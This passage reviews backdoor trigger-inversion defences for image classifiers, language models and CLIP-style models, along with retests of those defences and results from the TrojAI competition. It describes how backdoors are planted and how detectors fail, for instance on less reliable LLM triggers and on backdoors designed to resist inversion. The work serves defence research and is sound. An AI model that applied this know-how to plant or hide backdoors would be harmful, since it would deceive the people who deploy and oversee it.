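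Sun and Kolter call a recovered trigger "successful" if it fools the model and "faithful" if it resembles the trigger that the attacker planted. ASR-Inv measures only success, so a trigger can score well without being faithful. In UNICORN's own comparison, the patches found by Neural Cleanse, K-arm, TABOR and the topological method fooled the Moon-filter models on 68–74% of images, even though these methods cannot represent the Moon filter. UNICORN's trigger fooled the models on 97.5%, which makes it more successful but does not show that it is a Moon filter.

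The evidence that the recovered triggers match the planted ones is weaker. In example pictures, UNICORN recovered a yellow patch in the same corner as the planted one, and for filters, WaNet and BppAttack it recovered changes that cover the whole image. Wang and colleagues also compared the activations that the planted and recovered triggers produce in EfficientNetB0 models, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity was 0.88 for the patch, 0.80 for WaNet, 0.72 for the 1977 filter and 0.69 for BppAttack. Without a baseline, such as the similarity between a triggered image and an ordinary image of the target class, it is hard to tell how close a match 0.7 is.

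Changes in this score are more informative than its level. When the researchers relaxed the disentanglement threshold from 0.5 to 5, the similarity fell to 0.62 for the patch and 0.50 for the filter. So the threshold seems to guide the search towards the planted trigger, as well as triggers that work on new images.

The results for mask size are harder to explain. The planted 3 × 3 patch covers 0.9% of the image, so a mask limited to 1% should have room for it. But the similarity was only 0.46 with that limit, compared with 0.88 when the mask could cover 10%. Either P did not produce a representation close to ordinary pixels, even though this trigger needs no other, or the tight limit made the search too difficult. In both cases, the space UNICORN finds need not be the one the attacker used.

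Wang and colleagues accept that the recovered trigger may differ from the planted one. They attribute this to the attacks, which they call "inaccurate" because a model trained on one trigger also reacts to similar ones. They found pixel-space attacks more accurate than the rest. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, plotted activations for IAD and found that samples with UNICORN's recovered trigger were far from those with the planted one.

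This may not matter for detection, since any trigger that only a backdoored model would react to exposes the backdoor. Repair is more demanding. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) tested models with BadNets, Blend, WaNet and IAD backdoors after several defences had reduced the planted trigger's success rate to chance level. Alternative triggers, which look different from the planted one, still worked more than 90% of the time.

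These alternatives were small changes computed separately for each image, and such changes can fool clean models too. Abad and colleagues therefore checked whether the alternatives could move the activations in the same direction as the planted trigger, and found that they could. If one backdoor responds to many triggers, retraining the model to ignore the one UNICORN recovered may leave the others working.

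The FeatureRE paper had partly addressed this question by showing that flipping the recovered activations also disabled the planted trigger. UNICORN's second mask, m′, marks activations in the same layer, so Wang and colleagues could have run the same experiment, but they did not report doing so.

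## 2024 to 2026: retests by other groups and later methods

In 2024, two groups presenting rival methods reran FeatureRE and UNICORN on backdoored models they had trained themselves. Both groups reported worse results than the original papers did, but they disagreed about where FeatureRE and UNICORN fail.

### BTI-DBF starts from the benign activations

Xu and colleagues, whose plot showed UNICORN's triggers for IAD far from the planted ones, also tested whether recovered triggers lead to the right label. For each attack on CIFAR-10, they trained ten ResNet18 models with different target labels and ran every inversion method five times on each model, giving 50 trials per method. In each trial, they fed the model the images that the method had altered and took the most common prediction as the method's answer. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The table shows the percentage of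 trials in which each method found the target label. BTI-DBF is Xu and colleagues' own method.

| Attack | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Blend | 100 | 92 | 96 | 100 |
| Label-consistent | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| WaNet | 16 | 18 | 86 | 100 |
| IAD | 18 | 22 | 18 | 100 |
| BppAttack | 16 | 16 | 34 | 98 |

By this measure, FeatureRE was hardly better than Neural Cleanse on WaNet and IAD, two of the attacks it was built for. UNICORN did well on WaNet, but only on this dataset. It found the target in 34% of trials on traffic signs and 28% on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

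The test may understate what FeatureRE finds. FeatureRE checks its result only on patched activations, so its altered images may miss the target label even when the search has found the right activations. The repair results fit this explanation. Flipping the activations that FeatureRE had marked cut the planted trigger's success rate from over 99% to 0.02% for WaNet and 0.39% for IAD. But the same repair left the rate at 35% for BadNets, 41% for Blend and 100% for BppAttack, which Zhenting Wang and Ma had designed.

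Xu and colleagues blame the order of the search. FeatureRE and UNICORN look first for the backdoor's activations, of which the defender has no examples, so they must guess the trigger's general form and try one label after another. BTI-DBF looks first for the benign activations, which any clean image supplies. It splits the model into the same two parts as FeatureRE, A and B, and solves

minimize over m: loss(B(m · a), y) − loss(B((1 − m) · a), y)

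where a is a clean image's activations and y is its correct label. The activations inside the mask should be enough for the right answer, and those outside it should give a wrong one.

BTI-DBF then trains a U-Net to alter images slightly, keeping the activations inside the mask the same and changing those outside as much as possible. In the invented four-number layer, the mask would be close to (1, 1, 0, 0). For the cat, whose activations are (3, 1, 0, 4), the U-Net would keep the 3 and the 1 and change the 0 and the 4 as much as it could. Neither step uses a target label. The defender learns it at the end from the label the model gives the altered images. A single search therefore replaces the scan over labels. This search took about 60 seconds, less than a twentieth of UNICORN's time.

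Without the first step, the method found the target in only 24% of trials for WaNet and 22% for IAD. To repair a model, the researchers retrained it on the altered images with their correct labels, then repeated the inversion and retraining for five rounds. This brought the success rate of every attack in the main tests below 10% on all three datasets and lowered benign accuracy by at most 4.2 points. It also reduced the success rate of the composite attack, whose backdoor overlaps heavily with ordinary features, from 97% to 2%.

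### BAN disturbs the weights

Another team, led by Xiaoyun Xu, ran the second retest. *BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested detection on 360 CIFAR-10 models. Each of three architectures had 20 clean models and 20 for each of five attacks. The table shows how many models each method flagged across the three architectures, out of 60 per row.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | FeatureRE | UNICORN | BTI-DBF (modified) | BAN |
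|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 56 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 59 |
| Blend | 59 | 48 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| WaNet | 34 | 47 | 55 | 48 | 59 |
| IAD | 0 | 37 | 44 | 54 | 59 |
| BppAttack | 9 | 33 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Clean | 0 | 10 | 20 | 9 | 0 |

The paper summarizes these counts as mean accuracies of 60.6% for Neural Cleanse, 72.5% for FeatureRE, 78.6% for UNICORN and 97.2% for BAN. These averages are misleading, because five-sixths of the models had backdoors and a program that flagged every model would score 83%. If clean and backdoored models were weighted equally, Neural Cleanse would score 76%, FeatureRE 77%, UNICORN 74% and BAN 98%. FeatureRE and UNICORN caught many backdoors that Neural Cleanse missed, but with equal weighting, false alarms cancelled out most of FeatureRE's gain and all of UNICORN's.

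The counts still support the original argument for moving beyond pixel patches. Neural Cleanse detected none of the IAD models, while FeatureRE detected 37 and UNICORN, which Wang and colleagues had not tested on IAD, detected 44. FeatureRE's results also varied with architecture. It detected 76 of 100 backdoored ResNet18 models, 81 of 100 DenseNet121 models and only 54 of 100 VGG16 models.

Both methods did worse than Neural Cleanse on BadNets and Blend, the two simplest attacks. In the BAN paper, Xu and colleagues suggest that the newer methods depend on prominent backdoor activations, which a patch may not produce. To test this, they separated the activations with a mask like BTI-DBF's and passed only those outside the mask to the last layer. In a BadNets model, these activations were still enough to classify clean images correctly, with a loss of 0.26. The loss was higher for WaNet (2.34),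 IAD (2.25) and BppAttack (2.80), which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of stronger backdoor activations.

Part of this contrast comes from the size of the masks. The mask covered 28% of the layer for BadNets, but 90% for WaNet and 96% for IAD. With almost nothing left outside the mask, the model can do no better than chance, which gives a loss of 2.30 for ten classes. The paper has more convincing evidence from another experiment, in which the attacker poisoned different shares of the training images with the BadNets patch. The loss was 0.35 at 5% poisoning but 4.27 at 50%, far worse than chance. A patch can therefore produce prominent activations if the attacker poisons enough images.

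BAN tries to expose a weak backdoor by disturbing the model's weights. It multiplies each neuron's weights and bias by a number close to 1, within 30% on CIFAR-10, and chooses the numbers that cause the most errors on clean images. These errors spread over many classes in a clean model but concentrate on the target label in a backdoored one, because the backdoor provides a shortcut to that label. The result varies between runs, so BAN also uses a mask before the last layer to remove the benign activations. If the remaining activations send most images to one label, it flags the model. BAN requires no assumption about the trigger's form, but it doesn't recover a trigger for the defender to inspect.

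The same paper found that the original BTI-DBF flagged only 5 of 20 BadNets models, 7 of 20 WaNet models and no Blend models. Its formula lets the mask grow until it covers the whole layer, leaving nothing outside the mask to identify as the backdoor. Adding a penalty on the mask's size raised the counts to 18, 18 and 20, respectively. The table shows results for this modified version.

### Why the figures conflict

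The BTI-DBF paper ran both methods with their default settings, whereas the BAN paper changed the settings for detection. Xu and colleagues report that FeatureRE's defaults failed even on BadNets, so they raised the limit on the standard deviation of the masked activations from 0.25 to 1.2. The new limit is almost five times as high and barely enforces FeatureRE's requirement that these activations hardly vary. They also allowed larger changes to the image. In the original experiments, looser limits had produced more false alarms.

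UNICORN had the opposite problem. With its default settings, it flagged every model, including clean ones. Among other changes, the researchers cut the mask limit from 10% to 1%. In the UNICORN paper, the same change had made recovered patches much less similar to the planted ones.

Lack of data does not explain the weaker results, since both methods had 500 clean CIFAR-10 images in the BAN paper and 2,500 in the BTI-DBF paper, compared with 100 in the original experiments. The backdoors may have mattered more. The patch measured 2 × 2 pixels in one retest and 3 × 3 in the other, and each group trained its own models. The methods also had to find the target label of a model known to have a backdoor in one retest, but decide whether a model had a backdoor in the other.

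The two retests agree more closely on repair, partly because the BAN paper kept FeatureRE's defaults for that test. In both, FeatureRE almost eliminated WaNet and IAD but left Blend at about 40% and BppAttack at 98% or more. The retests disagree only on BadNets, which FeatureRE left at 35% in one and almost 100% in the other. The FeatureRE paper had already reported success on WaNet and IAD, so the retests mainly show which attacks the repair fails to remove.

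Xu and colleagues' results also make FeatureRE's successes less impressive. Retraining models on only clean images, equal to 5% of the training set, reduced WaNet to 1.1% and IAD to 0.5%. It also reduced BppAttack, on which FeatureRE had failed, to 4.5%.

The BAN paper reports that FeatureRE left attack success rates of 84–92% on all-to-all backdoors. This comparison should be disregarded because the researchers ran FeatureRE only for label 0, and a search for one label cannot be expected to remove a backdoor that leads to ten. They reasoned that FeatureRE is designed for all-to-one attacks, but Wang and colleagues had reported a successful all-to-all repair with it.

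Each group had more reason to tune its own method than the ones it was compared with, so the two groups' agreement on BppAttack is the strongest evidence against the original results. UNICORN's triggers worked 99.3% of the time on BppAttack in the original ResNet18 comparison, but UNICORN found the target in 34% of trials in one retest and flagged 40 of 60 models in the other.

### The TrojAI competition

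From 2020, TrojAI, which funded both methods, ran a competition in which teams submitted detectors and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested them on models the teams had not seen. This avoided the problem of rivals testing one another's methods. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call trigger inversion "arguably the most successful approach" in the competition and count it as successful in more than half of the rounds.

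The report lists scores from 17 rounds as AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one; guessing gives 0.5. The Purdue team, whose project included Ma, scored 0.90–0.92 in four image-classification rounds between June 2020 and February 2021. All four came before the FeatureRE and UNICORN papers, and the list names teams rather than methods, so it provides no independent score for either method. The chapter on inversion repeats the original papers' figures for both methods and does not discuss the retests.

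The list also makes inversion look better by including near-perfect scores for game-playing agents from a method that, according to the report itself, does not explicitly reconstruct a trigger.

Reese and colleagues acknowledge that inversion assumes a trigger that is consistent and small in feature space. They add that it can work poorly when several triggers lead to the same label or when a trigger resembles ordinary content. Citing FeatureRE as an example, they also warn that methods based on inner activations may transfer poorly between architectures. FeatureRE's low count on VGG16 in the BAN paper fits that warning.

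According to the report, patches will probably remain the main threat to object detectors, which locate things in a scene. An attacker can stick a patch on a real object, but applying a filter would mean changing the whole scene. Scanning a detector is hard because there are so many possibilities to search. Existing scanners took about 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, from the Purdue team, finished in a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising objects and regions, and scored 0.95 in that round.

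### Language models and image-text models

Words pose a different problem because gradient descent needs values it can change in small steps. The Purdue team's PICCOLO replaces an unknown trigger word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts them. It then collects likely words and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, without trying to recover the exact trigger. On 3,839 models from three rounds, its AUC was about 0.9. A later method, DBS, starts with a blend of many words and gradually forces the search to settle on one. Retraining with its triggers reduced the attacks' success rate from 98.7% to 5.8%.

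For large language models, which write text instead of choosing a label, the team's BAIT method looks for the attacker's chosen response rather than the trigger. A backdoored model has learned that response as a fixed sequence, so it tends to produce the rest when the first word is added to an ordinary prompt. BAIT tries every entry in the vocabulary as the first word and looks for one that leads to the same confident continuation across many prompts. Its average AUC was 0.98 in tests on 125 models, and it scored a perfect 1.00 in the competition.

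That round used fixed strings of text for both the trigger and the response, the textual equivalent of a fixed patch. The triggers also had to work more than 95% of the time. Four detectors had perfect scores, but when evaluators tried them on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, the same kind of test lowered the median score by less than 0.05. Despite the perfect scores, Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem.

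Models such as CLIP, which score how well an image matches a piece of text, have no fixed list of labels to scan. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) first computes a single disturbance that causes errors when added to any image, then compares the model's predictions with and without it. If "teapot" rose from 1% of predictions to 60%, for example, it would become the suspected target. The method then searches for a trigger that makes images match that text and retrains the neurons that respond to the trigger. Against BadCLIP, a leading attack on such models, this reduced the attack's success rate from 98.36% to 0.49%.

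InverTune's search uses the older Neural Cleanse formula, including the penalty on the mask's size, so the arguments for FeatureRE and UNICORN over Neural Cleanse also apply to it. A wrong guess in InverTune's first step would also direct the search at the wrong text.

### Whether any working trigger will do

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, acknowledge that a defender who knows the target label can bring an attack's success rate below 30% without the exact trigger, by retraining with random images as triggers. But they argue that newer attacks make precise recovery more important. If the trigger overlaps with a person's face, for example, an imprecise search may reconstruct the face and miss the trigger. Their method pushes each image away from its own class instead of towards a target class, which reduces the influence of the target's ordinary features.

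Across six combinations of attack and dataset, they found that repair worked better when the recovered trigger was closer to the planted one. This pattern depends largely on one attack, which adds a wave of stripes across the whole image. In its two cases, the recovered triggers differed from the planted ones by an average of 0.23 and 0.29 per pixel, and the attack still succeeded 2.2% and 2.6% of the time after repair. In the other four cases, the difference was at most 0.07 and the remaining success rate at most 0.22%. The wave may be harder to remove for other reasons, and repair with even these imprecise triggers brought its success rate below 3%. The comparison included Neural Cleanse and two other early methods, but not FeatureRE or UNICORN.

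Hwang and Seok (2026), in *What Response Marginals Miss*, ask how many queries a defender needs to find any trigger that works often enough. Their defender sees only the label the model returns, while the defender in the FeatureRE and UNICORN papers has all the weights. They construct two families of models in which each candidate trigger has the same success rate and, averaged over the family, each query returns the same mix of labels. With 48 possible models and 48 candidate triggers, the best strategy needs at most 5 queries for one family and 15 for the other.

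The difference comes from how much the defender learns when a trigger fails. A label other than the target can rule out half of the main group of possible models in the first family, but may rule out only one in the second. If the defender learns only whether each trigger worked, both families need 47 queries. The researchers trained image classifiers that behaved exactly as the theory required, although they built these models for the purpose and gave the defender a complete list of candidates. A trigger's success rate therefore does not determine how hard it is to find a working trigger. Hwang and Seok also point to recent backdoors designed to resist inversion while working reliably for the attacker.
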